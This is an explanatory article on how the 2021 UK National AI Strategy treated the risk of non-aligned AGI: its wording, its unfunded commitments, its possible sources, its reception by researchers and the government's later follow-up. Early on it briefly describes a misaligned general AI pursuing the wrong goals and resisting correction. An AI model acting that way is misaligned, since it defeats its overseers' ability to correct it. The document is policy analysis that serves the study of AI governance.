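# The 2021 UK National AI Strategy on non-aligned AGI: text, origins, reception and follow-up

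## What the strategy says about non-aligned AGI

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence that ministers presented to Parliament in September 2021. Most of it concerns skills, research, computing capacity and the spread of AI through the economy. Near the end of the governance chapter, the government states that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Few people outside specialist circles were discussing this risk at the time, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

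Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. The systems of 2021 were much narrower, with uses such as recommending films or predicting the shapes of proteins. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what people intend or value, and non-aligned if it pursues something else. Researchers more often say "misaligned" or "unaligned". They worry that a system with general abilities and the wrong goals might do great harm, and might resist correction, without anyone intending it. Misuse, in which a person uses a working system to harm others, is a separate problem. The government dealt with non-alignment and misuse under one heading, and much of what it promised applies more readily to misuse.

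### Publication and aims

Boris Johnson's Conservative government published the strategy on 22 September 2021, during London Tech Week. Ministers presented it as the country's first national AI strategy in the launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*. Business secretary Kwasi Kwarteng and digital secretary Nadine Dorries wrote the forewords. Their shared heading repeats the ambition to make the UK an AI superpower, although the executive summary describes the UK as one already. Dorries promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world".

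The plan has three parts, which the government called pillars:

- investment in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI development needs
- the spread of AI to all sectors and regions of the economy
- national and international governance that encourages innovation and protects the public.

The Office for AI published the strategy and took responsibility for delivering it. Dorries's written statement to both Houses, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (UK Parliament, 2021), describes the office as a joint unit of the digital and business departments. The AI Council, an independent committee of experts, had called for a national strategy and helped gather evidence for it.

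The strategy mentions AGI in two places, but the term is absent from the parts ministers used to present the plan, including both forewords, the executive summary, the press release and Dorries's statement.

### "The longer term"

One mention of AGI is in the introduction, under the heading "The longer term". The strategy first warns about forecasts, noting that since the 1950s waves of hype have given way to "AI winters", when interest and funding fell, because the promised results always remained "about 20 years away". It then concedes that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but says that concern about AI safety is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

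The government said its "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing systems. It then took what it called a "firm stance" on the future, saying it would watch how the technology evolves, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". The last of these is the most ambitious statement in either text because directing AI, unlike watching it, requires some influence over the people who build it. The government did not explain where that influence would come from.

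Three notes accompany this paragraph. The HTML version of the strategy, which the UK government put online on launch day, gives their contents:

- Note 4, on the phrase "non-human-aligned systems", leads to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence".
- Note 5, on the claim about the fringes of the field, leads to *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
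- Note 6, on the "human-aligned direction", leads to a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

A magazine article and a book are enough to show that serious people held the concern, but they are weak evidence of how widely the field shared it. A survey of researchers would have been better evidence, and the government cited none here. None of the notes is attached to the term AGI itself.

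In the rest of the text, the government tried to keep AGI in proportion. "Full AGI", it wrote, would transform almost every aspect of life, but other challenges could arrive much sooner. It compared AI with the combustion engine, the car, the computer and the internet, and expected disruption on that scale before any system "wakes up". That phrase somewhat confuses the issue, because alignment concerns what a capable system pursues and whether people can correct it, so a system with no awareness could still be dangerous. In its closing lines, the government accepted a responsibility to look at "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI", as well as the threats the country already faces from dual-use technology, which has both civil and hostile uses.

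### The AGI passage

The better-known text comes 43 pages later, in a section headed "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", the last part of the governance pillar before its list of actions. AGI appears by name only in the first of the section's eight sentences.

That sentence, which forms its own paragraph, goes further than the introduction, where the government took the possibility of AGI seriously. It says the government also takes seriously the specific risk of non-aligned AGI and "the unforeseeable changes" it would bring to the UK and the world. The strategy gives no argument or source for this statement, and doesn't estimate how likely or how near the danger might be.

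From the second sentence onward, the passage is mostly about present risks, mainly from hostile people. The government listed deepfakes, targeted misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and sophisticated attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. It called for a broad view of the implications as AI becomes "more general" and is "simply used in more domains", but it is unclear whether it meant a change in what AI can do or just wider adoption. The passage returns to the long-term concern once, when it mentions "unsafe future versions of the technology itself". That description would cover misaligned AGI, but also later systems that are unsafe in other ways.

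### The commitments

The second half of the passage consists of promises. More appear in the list of ten actions at the end of the governance pillar and in a summary table at the front of the document. The government set no success criteria for any of them, so the last column of the table below lists evidence an outsider could look for.

| Who acts | What the government promised | Deadline | Money | How to check |
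|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including reviews of technical expertise in government and of the value of research infrastructure | None | None stated | A published assessment, or a record of which departments took part |
| "The government" | Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | None | None stated | A named team or a regular set of measures; no baseline exists for comparison |
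| No one named | Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning (systematic watching for developments that may matter to policy) to raise awareness of AI safety | 6 months in the PDF; 6 to 12 months in the HTML version | None stated | Whether such functions exist, and in which department |
| No one named; partners are national security, defence and leading researchers | Work to understand catastrophic risks and how to prevent or reduce them | "Next 12 months and beyond" | None stated | Published findings or a programme of joint work |
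| Central government, with the national security apparatus | Consider "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue | None | None stated | Mentions in national security documents; secret work would leave no public trace |
| Ministers, under the National Security and Investment Act | Reduce risks from a small number of "potentially concerning actors" | "Next 12 months and beyond" | None stated | Published decisions under the Act |
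| Government, through the National Resilience Strategy | Review the approach to emerging technologies | None; the resilience strategy was still to come | None stated | The text of that strategy |
| Ministry of Defence | Set out how it will develop and use AI | 3 months | None stated | Publication of the document |
| National AI Research and Innovation Programme | Support safety through an emphasis on AI theory | "Next 12 months and beyond" for the programme's launch | None stated in the passage | Grants for theoretical work that bears on safety |

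The Ministry of Defence's promise is the easiest to verify, but it has the least to do with AGI. The commitments closest to the long-term risk are about processes and understanding. The Office for AI's assessment sounds the most substantial, but its named examples are the government's own expertise and the value of research infrastructure, and neither involves examining an AI system. Both are sensible starting points for a government that doubts its own technical knowledge.

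None of the first five commitments appears in all three of the summary table, the action list and the running text. Horizon scanning is only in the summary table. The Office for AI's assessment is in the running text and is action 9 on the list, but it is not in the summary table. The promises to monitor progress and to consider AI as a top-level security issue are only in the running text. Horizon scanning may have been a shorter name for the assessment, or an earlier version of it, but the government did not connect the two.

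The promise on catastrophic risks appears in both lists with different wording. In the summary, the aim is to understand "what public sector actions can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In action 10, it is to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The summary covers only public sector actions and combines reducing risk with advancing AI. Action 10 sets a stricter standard for judging the government's performance, because it has neither limit and aims for prevention rather than mitigation. In both versions, however, the government promises only to work towards understanding, so it could keep the promise without preventing anything. The AGI passage itself does not use the phrase "catastrophic risks", and neither list mentions AGI by name.

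### Differences between versions

The PDF on the government's website is labelled "Version 1.2". The change log on the UK government's publication page lists only the first release and an infographic from December 2022, so it doesn't explain the revision. Copies from launch day show that the wording on AGI stayed the same. Both passages are identical in the HTML version. *UK's new 10 year National AI Strategy released today*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where AI risk is a common topic, also quotes them identically except for a hyphen. The HTML version and the PDF differ elsewhere, for instance in the definition of AI and in the summary's entries on international work.

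The PDF and HTML versions differ on the timing of one commitment, horizon scanning. The PDF lists it under the "next 6 months" and the HTML version under the "next 6-12 months". *UK launches National AI Strategy*, Whittaker's launch-day note for the law firm Burges Salmon, reproduced the table with the longer range. The government probably meant the longer range, because the table's next row starts at twelve months and a row ending at six would leave a six-month gap. Counted from publication, the shorter deadline fell in March 2022 and the longer one in September 2022.

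### What the passage leaves out

In the strategy, the government defined AI broadly as machines that do tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and admitted that no single definition would suit every purpose. It did not define AGI. It used "full AGI", "more general AI" and "narrow and more general AI" without defining the boundaries between them. It promised to monitor progress, but did not state a threshold at which the long-term risk would become a near one, or what officials would do if they saw that threshold approaching.

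The AGI passage also sets no budget. The government reported that it had put more than £2.3 billion into AI since 2014. Its examples include £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service, £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles, and up to £100 million for doctoral training centres. None of the examples is for research on long-term safety.

The strategy did not create a new institution to take charge of non-aligned AGI. It gave the assessment to the existing Office for AI, which also had to deliver the rest of the strategy. The horizon scanning "functions" could have meant a new team, but the government did not assign them to any organisation.

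The passage puts no duty on companies that develop AI to test systems for dangerous behaviour, report what they find or tell the government what they are building. The one legal power it mentions, the National Security and Investment Act, allows ministers to scrutinise and block acquisitions of companies or their technology on security grounds, but gives no general control over how developers design their systems. Any wider rules would have had to come through a White Paper on AI regulation, which the government promised for early 2022. The main options for that paper, none of them specific to AGI, were to remove existing burdens, leave AI to the regulators of each sector, or add principles that apply across sectors.

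### The status of a command paper

The strategy is Command Paper 525. According to The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper*, departments use command papers for major initiatives that will interest Parliament, such as strategies, consultation papers, treaties and draft bills. A minister presents the paper, nominally at the sovereign's command, but this does not make its contents law. The UK Parliament describes command papers as conveying information or decisions that the government thinks Parliament should know about.

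Courts have been reluctant to treat policy statements as binding. In *London Borough of Hillingdon v Secretary of State for Transport*, Carnwath (2010) held that the government's decisions in favour of a third runway at Heathrow were "no more than policy statements without any direct substantive effects at this stage", and said it was settled law that "no policy can be set in stone". A government may keep to a policy for consistency, but it must be willing to reconsider it as circumstances change.

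Courts can, however, hold the government to a clear promise about procedure. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), a barristers' summary, describes a case in which the High Court did so. In a 2003 White Paper, the government had promised full public consultation before deciding whether to change its policy of not supporting new nuclear power stations. It changed the policy in 2006 after a consultation that the judge found seriously flawed, and the court declared the decision unlawful. Neither case concerned AI. The AGI passage creates no rights and contains no promise to consult, so it is hard to see what a court could have enforced if the government had let the commitments lapse.

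The government did make some provision for political accountability. In the strategy's introduction it promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage before the end of 2021, but on the last pages it promised only a plan "in the near future". Dorries told Parliament that the Office for AI would publish an execution and monitoring plan. The government also promised to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals, but did not say whether any would cover AI safety. It gave the AI Council a part in holding the government to account for the strategy's actions.

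## What public sources show about where the wording came from

Neither the strategy nor the other documents discussed below name the person who drafted the AGI passage. There may be no single author, because officials in several departments usually comment on a strategy before ministers approve it. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of the people the government credited, the proposals outsiders had already made, and later claims about who had influence.

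### The sources the government credited

The strategy's acknowledgements are the best evidence because they are the government's own account of its process. The government credited the AI Council with a "central role in gathering evidence" and called the Council's Roadmap "a valuable set of recommendations". It also thanked the people who had answered a survey that the Council ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Council also had a practical link to the drafters, since the Office for AI served as its secretariat.

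The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, makes 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and public trust, and the adoption of AI. It contains a recognisable early version of the national strategy's agenda, but does not mention AGI, the alignment of AI systems or the possibility that AI might cause a catastrophe. It does use the word "aligned", but to describe foreign states that are "sometimes not well aligned to the UK interest".

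The Council came closest to the subject when it urged "planning for the next 10-50 years" and proposed an ambitious research programme on safe, ethical and explainable AI. It expected this programme to speed up the use of AI in many sectors, so it treated safety mainly as a way to earn trust and increase adoption. The Council also wanted to train officials to assess AI systems themselves. This resembles the government's later promise to evaluate its own technical expertise, but the Council wanted the training to help departments buy AI products intelligently.

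One possible trace of the Roadmap in the strategy's introduction is the mention of the "AI winters", which appears in both documents. The UK AI Council argued that "this time things are different", whereas the government took the winters as a warning about forecasts. "AI winter" is a stock phrase in the field, so the drafters could have taken it from many other sources.

The Council's acknowledgements offer more clues to the wording's origin than its recommendations do. The Council thanked outside experts including Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, whose book on the control of advanced AI the government later cited in the Strategy's introduction. Russell, one of the best-known advocates of alignment research, was therefore already in touch with the government's advisers. But the Roadmap left out his main concern, and the acknowledgement doesn't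 record what he told them.

The OECD's *AI Ecosystem Survey* (2025), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, describes a Turing Institute survey from June 2021 with questions grouped under the Roadmap's four themes, none of which was long-term safety. The results that the UK government quoted in the strategy are about the labour market: 81% of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping AI talent, and only 18% thought enough training was available to the workforce. Respondents may have raised AGI under another heading, but the government did not cite the survey in support of the AGI passage.

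Officials were also gathering information elsewhere. *Contribute to 'AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey'*, an invitation from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, describes the survey as "one part of the wider information gathering work" for the strategy. The Council held further discussions with the AI community after January 2021, and any private advice it gave could have gone beyond the Roadmap.

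The sources the government credited therefore explain why it wrote a strategy and much of what went into it, but not why it included a passage on non-aligned AGI.

### Proposals from outside government

Researchers on extreme risks had been making proposals much closer to the passage. The most important came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. In June 2021, three months before the strategy, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) published *Future Proof*, a programme for preparing the UK for global disasters, with chapters on biological threats and AI. They said they wanted the government to build extreme risks into its "upcoming AI strategy".

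The authors had worked in or advised government. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Angus Mercer had worked in a secretary of state's office, and Sophie Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. They would have known whom to approach, though this doesn't prove that they influenced the strategy.

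In their chapter on AI, Ord and colleagues warned about misuse, accidents and gradual changes to society. They also identified an extreme risk from human-level AI that is "not aligned with human objectives and values". They complained that policymakers often discussed bias and transparency but put very few resources into the full range of risks that worried safety researchers.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that companies were developing and deploying AI faster than traditional governance could keep up, and that governments should build their own means of measuring it. Governments would, for example, track research through publications and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), assess the maturity of particular capabilities, and check systems already in use for harm. Whittlestone was a researcher at the Centre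 for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and Clark was a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. CSER announced the paper on 31 August 2021, about three weeks before the strategy came out.

*A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks* is an earlier but less likely source. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could radically and rapidly change human welfare or power. The author wrote the piece in 2019 as a personal exercise, applying the principles of British nuclear safety policy to AI, and posted it in 2022 as an unfinished draft with added comments. The author could not remember having firm plans to publish it. Nothing in it shows that officials had seen it before September 2021, so it is better evidence of ideas in circulation than of advice to government.

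The table compares the strategy's wording with the nearest proposals in each document.

| In the strategy | Ord and colleagues | Whittlestone and Clark | *A policy professional’s perspective on preventing TAI risks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI | Treat unaligned human-level AI as an extreme risk | Prepare for higher-stakes policy problems as AI advances | Recognise extreme risks from TAI, but only "further down the line" |
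| Evaluate technical expertise in government | Recruit AI experts through a new scheme, at £1.5 million a year | Build government capacity to measure AI | Improve hiring, retention and secondments of technical staff |
| Evaluate the value of research infrastructure | Provide free computing power for safety research and socially beneficial uses, at £35 million a year | Track who controls computing power, data and talent | Fund outside research on AI safety and ethics |
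| Monitor AI progress more precisely and promptly | Improve foresight and progress tracking, at £600,000 a year | Track research with publication data, benchmarks and open source data | Record and share cases of unexpected AI behaviour |
| Set up horizon scanning on AI safety | Fund research projects on AI foresight | Create early warning systems for risks and opportunities | Assess catastrophic risks at least 20 years ahead |

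*Future Proof* is the closest match overall because it contains a similar combination of proposals. In the AGI passage, the government proposed to assess long-term AI safety by evaluating "technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure", and in the next sentence it promised better monitoring of progress. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues had asked for expertise, computing power and progress tracking, and had also warned about unaligned human-level AI. Someone writing the passage from scratch would more naturally have proposed studying AI systems, or asking researchers how those systems might fail. It is plausible that a drafter had read the report, or had talked to people who shared its authors' views.

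However, three of the report's five AI recommendations have no real counterpart in the passage: keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, testing AI systems for weaknesses throughout their lives, and changing the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Where the topics do match, the government promised less. It said it would evaluate expertise, whereas Ord and colleagues wanted it to hire experts, and it included none of their cost figures. The strategy also promises a separate review of computing capacity, but the review's stated purposes are innovation, commercialisation and deployment, not safety.

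The vocabulary also differs. The report's AI chapter refers to "human-level" AI, while the strategy refers to AGI. The government's "non-aligned" means nearly the same as "not aligned", but specialists rarely use the term, which suggests that the drafter was paraphrasing an idea rather than copying a sentence.

Whittlestone and Clark's paper is the closest match for the promise on monitoring, including the reason given for it. They thought governance was failing to keep pace with AI development, and the government justified closer monitoring by "the speed at which AI developments are impacting our world". The published paper is less likely to have influenced the strategy directly, because it came out only three weeks earlier. That left little time to add a commitment to a strategy that several departments had to agree. An earlier draft or a conversation could have reached officials sooner,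 but there is no public record of either.

In the 2019 notes, the author wanted governments to prepare for transformative AI but doubted that they should officially recognise its dangers yet, because experts disagreed about them. By 2022 the author had gone further, writing that governments need not "directly or explicitly recognise AI existential risks" as long as their rules would still work if such risks emerged. The best-known sentence in the AGI passage is this kind of recognition. People who worried about AI did not all want the government to make such a statement, so the sentence can't be read as the standard request of a single movement.

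### Why similar wording is weak evidence

The similarities count for less because the documents are not independent of each other. Whittlestone wrote the paper with Clark and contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. She also contributed to a CSER submission to a House of Lords committee, *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, which called for "regular, transparent and formal foresight and horizon-scanning activities". The three documents show that a small group was consistently arguing for better foresight, but they do not show which of its publications, if any, an official used.

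Some of the requests were also too common to trace to a particular source. Horizon scanning was already routine in Whitehall. Ord and colleagues themselves praised the government's "good use of horizon-scanning and foresight capacity", and *A policy professional’s perspective on preventing TAI risks* describes such work in several departments in 2019. The AI Council's slides about its Roadmap included among the council's aims to "horizon scan for new AI technologies, applications and their impact". An official could have proposed the same thing for AI safety without reading any outside report. Calls for more technical expertise in government are at least as common.

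Published advice can also resemble later policy because its authors already know what officials are planning. CSER's researchers were in contact with government, and Avin and colleagues mention an earlier publication that drew on "in-depth discussions with UK government departments" about risk and foresight. In such discussions, an official who already wanted better monitoring of AI might have encouraged researchers to write about it, in which case the policy would have shaped the paper.

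The HTML version of the strategy has 54 notes, which cite companies, universities, think tanks and the government's own publications, but neither *Future Proof* nor Whittlestone and Clark's paper. This is only mild evidence against their influence, because the AGI passage has no notes and officials often use advice without citing it. The introduction's notes show that the drafters knew of Russell's book, so they could have taken his ideas directly from it rather than through a think tank.

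Drafts of the passage, comments from other departments or meeting notes would be much better evidence. They could show when the sentence on AGI first appeared, who asked for it and whether anyone tried to remove it.

### A minister's interest in extreme risks

At least one minister was interested in this kind of research before the strategy came out. In July 2021 the Cabinet Office asked for evidence for the National Resilience Strategy. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a 2022 briefing by Ord, Mercer and CSER's director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quotes Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General. Mordaunt thought the government should keep up with research by bodies such as the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", by which she evidently meant FHI. She hoped this would help it better understand humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters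 on an unprecedented scale.

Her remark makes the AGI passage less surprising, because two months earlier a minister had publicly named one of the main centres of research on catastrophic AI risk and treated AI as a possible threat to humanity. The passage also assigns the review of the government's approach to emerging technologies to the National Resilience Strategy, so officials working on AI and on resilience had some reason to talk to each other.

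Mordaunt's remark is good evidence that FHI's work had reached ministers, but weak evidence about who wrote the passage. In it she was speaking about resilience in general, and she did not mention alignment or AGI or propose anything for the AI strategy. The Office for AI also belonged to two departments other than hers.

### Claims of credit

One supporter of *Future Proof*, writing for an effective altruism audience, cited the passage as an example of the report's influence on government policy at the highest level. The supporter did not cite a document, name an official or explain how the report had this influence, and overstated the result by describing the whole passage as a section on AGI risk.

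Ord and Mercer, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, were more careful than the supporter. In their 2022 briefing, they welcomed the passage but didn't say that they had brought it about, even though the briefing promotes the report and its recommendations. They may still have influenced the wording, since people who advise governments often prefer to let ministers take the credit, but the people best placed to confirm the supporter's claim did not do so there.

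In the same briefing, CSER asked the government to build on the strategy by improving "foresight and progress tracking" and bringing in more technical expertise. These are the first two AI recommendations of *Future Proof*, in nearly the same words. If the report did influence the strategy, its authors evidently saw the strategy as a start on what they had asked for.

### Advisers in Downing Street

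The wording may also have come through the Prime Minister's office. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had a long-standing interest in AI and recruited people who shared it. In January 2020 he put a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, at the top of a job advert. Cummings may have made Downing Street more receptive to the subject, but he left in November 2020, two months before the AI Council called for a national strategy and ten months before the government published one.

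James Phillips, an adviser whom Cummings had recruited, later described AI researchers' private fears about the technology and the lack of attention from ministers. If ministers were as inattentive as he recalled, the sentence on AGI more likely came from officials or advisers than from a minister. Mordaunt would be a partial exception. But Phillips was describing the general mood in government, and neither his account nor the job advert includes a claim to have written or requested the passage.

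## How researchers and commentators responded

Researchers on extreme risks welcomed the AGI passage, which seems to have attracted little notice elsewhere. Toby Ord of FHI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER gave it the fullest welcome, in a joint statement soon after the strategy came out. They first praised the government's attention to trustworthy AI, diversity in the workforce and the views of people across society. They were "particularly" pleased that the government had seen the need for rigorous thinking about longer-term challenges, and said it was "taking a leadership position" by accepting responsibility for anticipating and managing the risks. They also offered their institutions' help.

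They wrote of "unprecedented" and "catastrophic" risks but did not mention AGI or alignment. Such risks could also come from misuse or accidents. When they welcomed the promise to work with leading researchers, they used the wording of the strategy's summary table, which is weaker than the wording of action 10.

They approved, but said the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding" in the coming Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. They did not say how much was required, although Ord had helped to cost similar proposals for *Future Proof* three months earlier. Their own institutions might have gained from such funding, but the point was fair, since the AGI passage had no budget.

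### Did the government promise what they said?

Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed four "important commitments". The strategy supports two of them fully.

| Commitment listed in the statement | What the government promised in the strategy |
|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | To set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning on AI safety |
| Progress monitoring | To work towards "more precise and timely" monitoring of AI |
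| AI safety research | A general AI research programme whose "emphasis on AI theory will support safety", and work with researchers to understand catastrophic risks |
| More computing power for academics | A study of the UK's computing needs |

The UK government said the research programme would fund basic research on low-power AI, difficult data sets, reasoning, how people interact with AI, and the mathematics behind the technology. It would also support technical and social research on making AI responsible and trustworthy. Some of this could help with safety, because a better theory of how AI systems learn might make their behaviour easier to predict. But the government did not reserve any of the programme for safety or explain how theory would support safety. The promised work on catastrophic risks is closer to safety research, though the government did not say that it would fund any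 new studies.

The claim about computing power is harder to defend. The government did acknowledge a "growing compute gap" between large companies and researchers, and said that sustained public and private investment would be necessary. It promised that the Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, would evaluate the needs of companies of all sizes and organisations adopting AI, as well as researchers. The strategy also mentions joint funding with IBM for a computing centre, but the government had announced that in June, and the centre was meant mainly to help industry and public bodies.

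Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh's list overstates what the government had promised on research and computing. They may have known of unpublished government plans, or they may have deliberately described soft promises as firm ones, since a minister finds it harder to drop a commitment after experts have publicly thanked the government for it.

### Other supporters

A thread on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, reproduced the passage and drew seven comments. One commenter was glad that the government had explicitly mentioned AGI safety and catastrophic risks. Another was impressed by the quality of the advice it had evidently received, but admitted not knowing what was normal for a British strategy document. Three comments were about the file formats, and the other two quoted the strategy. Two favourable remarks on a site where readers already cared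 about the subject are very weak evidence of wider opinion, or even of opinion among effective altruists.

The passage reached a larger audience a year later through State of AI (2022), an annual survey of the field by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth. One slide, headed "The UK is taking the lead on acknowledging these uncertain but catastrophic risks", quotes five extracts from the strategy. Benaich and Hogarth added "[We must]" before two of the extracts, which makes planned actions sound more urgent than they do in the original. They did not compare the UK with any other country, so the heading is an opinion offered without evidence.

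In the same survey, they predicted that within a year an elected politician in the UK, the US or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI laboratories in the same way as biosafety laboratories. They evidently did not think the strategy had already gone that far.

Benaich and Hogarth had some connections to the same network as FHI and CSER, though they belonged to neither. Hogarth declared an investment in Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had called for governments to monitor AI. One of their reviewers was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun as part of FHI.

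### Was this the first such statement?

In their 2022 briefing on national resilience, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer of CLTR described the passage as "significant progress". They wrote that the government had affirmed "for the first time" that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. This claim concerns only the UK government. The best available check on it is Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's history of British AI policy in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so they had reason to notice earlier such statements.

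They describe two occasions on which people in British politics had raised extreme risks from AI before the strategy:

- In April 2018 a House of Lords committee considered "superintelligent machines" far more able than people. It concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This was the view of a parliamentary committee, which does not speak for the government, and the committee was playing the risk down.
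- In September 2019 Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for an ageing population or "pink-eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race. He was Prime Minister, so this was certainly a government voice, but he asked a rhetorical question and did not set out a policy. Ritchie and colleagues note that no immediate action followed.

Penny Mordaunt's remark of July 2021 about humanity's prospects against AI is a third candidate, but it did not concern AGI or alignment.

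The claim therefore looks right if it means that the government had not formally recognised this particular risk in a policy document before, though a minister had already spoken of AI as a danger to humanity. Even this narrower reading is not certain, because a chapter-length history could easily miss a sentence in an obscure departmental paper.

It is harder to say whether the UK was ahead of other countries. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the EU's 2018 plans stressed economic benefits, data protection and ethical standards, while the US debate was mostly about national security and competition with China. These differences of emphasis do not prove that no other government had mentioned AGI. *UK's AI masterplan vs reality*, an article from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), reported that at least 25 countries already had AI strategies. Establishing that the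 UK was first would require checking all of them.

### What other commentators discussed

The government's press release did not mention the AGI passage. It included supportive comments from 14 leading figures in business, science and public bodies, none of whom mentioned AGI or catastrophic risk. One was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who spoke of faster scientific discovery and "the scale of the opportunity". Ritchie and colleagues write that DeepMind's progress had helped to start British concern about catastrophic risks from around 2012. The omission shows what ministers wanted journalists to write about, but it reveals little about what the 14 believed, because the government chose the comments and people invited to endorse a plan seldom dwell on its most alarming part.

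Some journalists closely followed the wording of the press release. ITPro's *UK publishes ten-year plan to become an 'AI superpower'* describes the strategy's three aims in almost the same words, and reports that the CBI, an employers' group, welcomed the plan as a "crucial step". Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower* quotes the release's main ministerial comment. The article's own discussion of risk includes algorithmic bias, discrimination and the misuse of personal and financial data.

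Law firms wrote for clients who wanted to know whether new rules were coming. Hogan Lovells' *UK government announces plan to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that the government had acknowledged a need for new legislation. This overstates the strategy's position, which left the question open. Allen & Overy's *The UK's National AI Strategy* explains how the plan grew out of the AI Council's Roadmap and other government strategies. Clifford Chance's *UK aims to become a global AI superpower* (2021) criticises the government's definitions of AI as imprecise. The criticism applies even more strongly to AGI, which the government did not define.

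Industry and universities had other interests. The trade association techUK (2021) wanted more help turning research into products and saw the planned AI Standards Hub as a way to export British regulatory practice. The University of Birmingham credited the UK's position in AI to basic research at universities and an innovative private sector. The IET's article questioned whether the UK could win business from rival nations. Kaushik (2021), in *UK’s roadmap to AI supremacy*, asked whether an "AI War" between countries was heating up.

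The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, held three meetings between June and September 2021 on what the strategy should contain. It then invited five experts to comment on the published version, as the group's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regulation* (2023) records.

The most detailed outside assessment came from Emre Kazim and six co-authors, who worked at University College London, the law firm CMS and Holistic AI, a start-up that sells software for auditing AI systems. The Global Legal Post published a short version, *Innovation and opportunity*. Kazim and his co-authors described the strategy as a "signalling" document through which the UK told the world about its economic and geopolitical plans. In their view, it did not amount to a strategy for developing ethical and well-governed AI.

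They worried that looser data protection could interrupt the flow of data between the UK and the EU, and that companies would follow the rules of the larger market, leaving the UK isolated. They also noted that the government had not said who would be liable when AI causes harm, or how it would consult people about new rules.

The short version, written for lawyers, does not mention AGI. A longer version for an academic journal does, but only to remark briefly that this part of the strategy is more speculative and touches on existential risk. The longer version also includes a passage on defence, security and risk that the short one omits. In it, the reviewers took the government's interest in these subjects as a sign of how seriously the British state regarded AI.

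### Criticism of the passage

Researchers and commentators appear to have published very little criticism of the AGI passage itself in the year after the strategy came out. The two obvious objections, that AGI is a distraction and that the promises were too weak, have to be inferred from comments on related subjects.

The Lords committee had made a version of the first objection in 2018, when it said that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". On this view, officials have limited time and should spend it on problems that already affect people, such as biased decisions and the misuse of personal data. The strategy partly meets this objection, because the government said that its "first focus" was on the effects of existing systems. Ritchie and colleagues likewise found that the regulatory focus in 2021 was still mainly on bias, transparency and disruption to jobs,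 with catastrophic risks left to proposals for future work at the end. Eight sentences without a budget had probably not diverted much from present harms. Ord and his co-authors had made the opposite complaint in *Future Proof*.

The second objection has more support in the published responses, although those who came closest to making it were polite. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh's condition about funding implies that the promises were worth little without money. Kazim and his co-authors complained that the strategy was a signal, and although this also fits the AGI passage well, they did not apply it there. The government could have replied that the strategy was meant only to set out its "strategic intent", with detailed and measurable plans to follow. Ministers had used the word "signal" in the foreword, but only about their plans for pro-innovation rules.

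The 2022 briefing contains the most practical version of this objection, though CSER presented it as advice about extreme risks in general. The briefing points out that the government's National Security Risk Assessment looked only two years ahead, which would exclude most long-term dangers. It also complains that no single person in government was accountable for managing risk. Its authors proposed a system with three levels:

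- Departments would manage the risks in their own areas from day to day.
- A central office under a chief risk officer would assign each risk to a minister and check what the minister did about it.
- An independent institute would audit the whole system and give expert advice.

This arrangement would have made a named minister personally responsible for the risk of non-aligned AGI, which the strategy did not do.

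## What the government reported doing afterwards

The government published its first account of progress, the AI Action Plan, on 18 July 2022, ten months after the strategy. The AI Action Plan covered all three pillars and listed dozens of grants, reviews and publications, but did not mention AGI, catastrophic risk, horizon scanning or the assessment of long-term AI safety.

### The 2022 Action Plan

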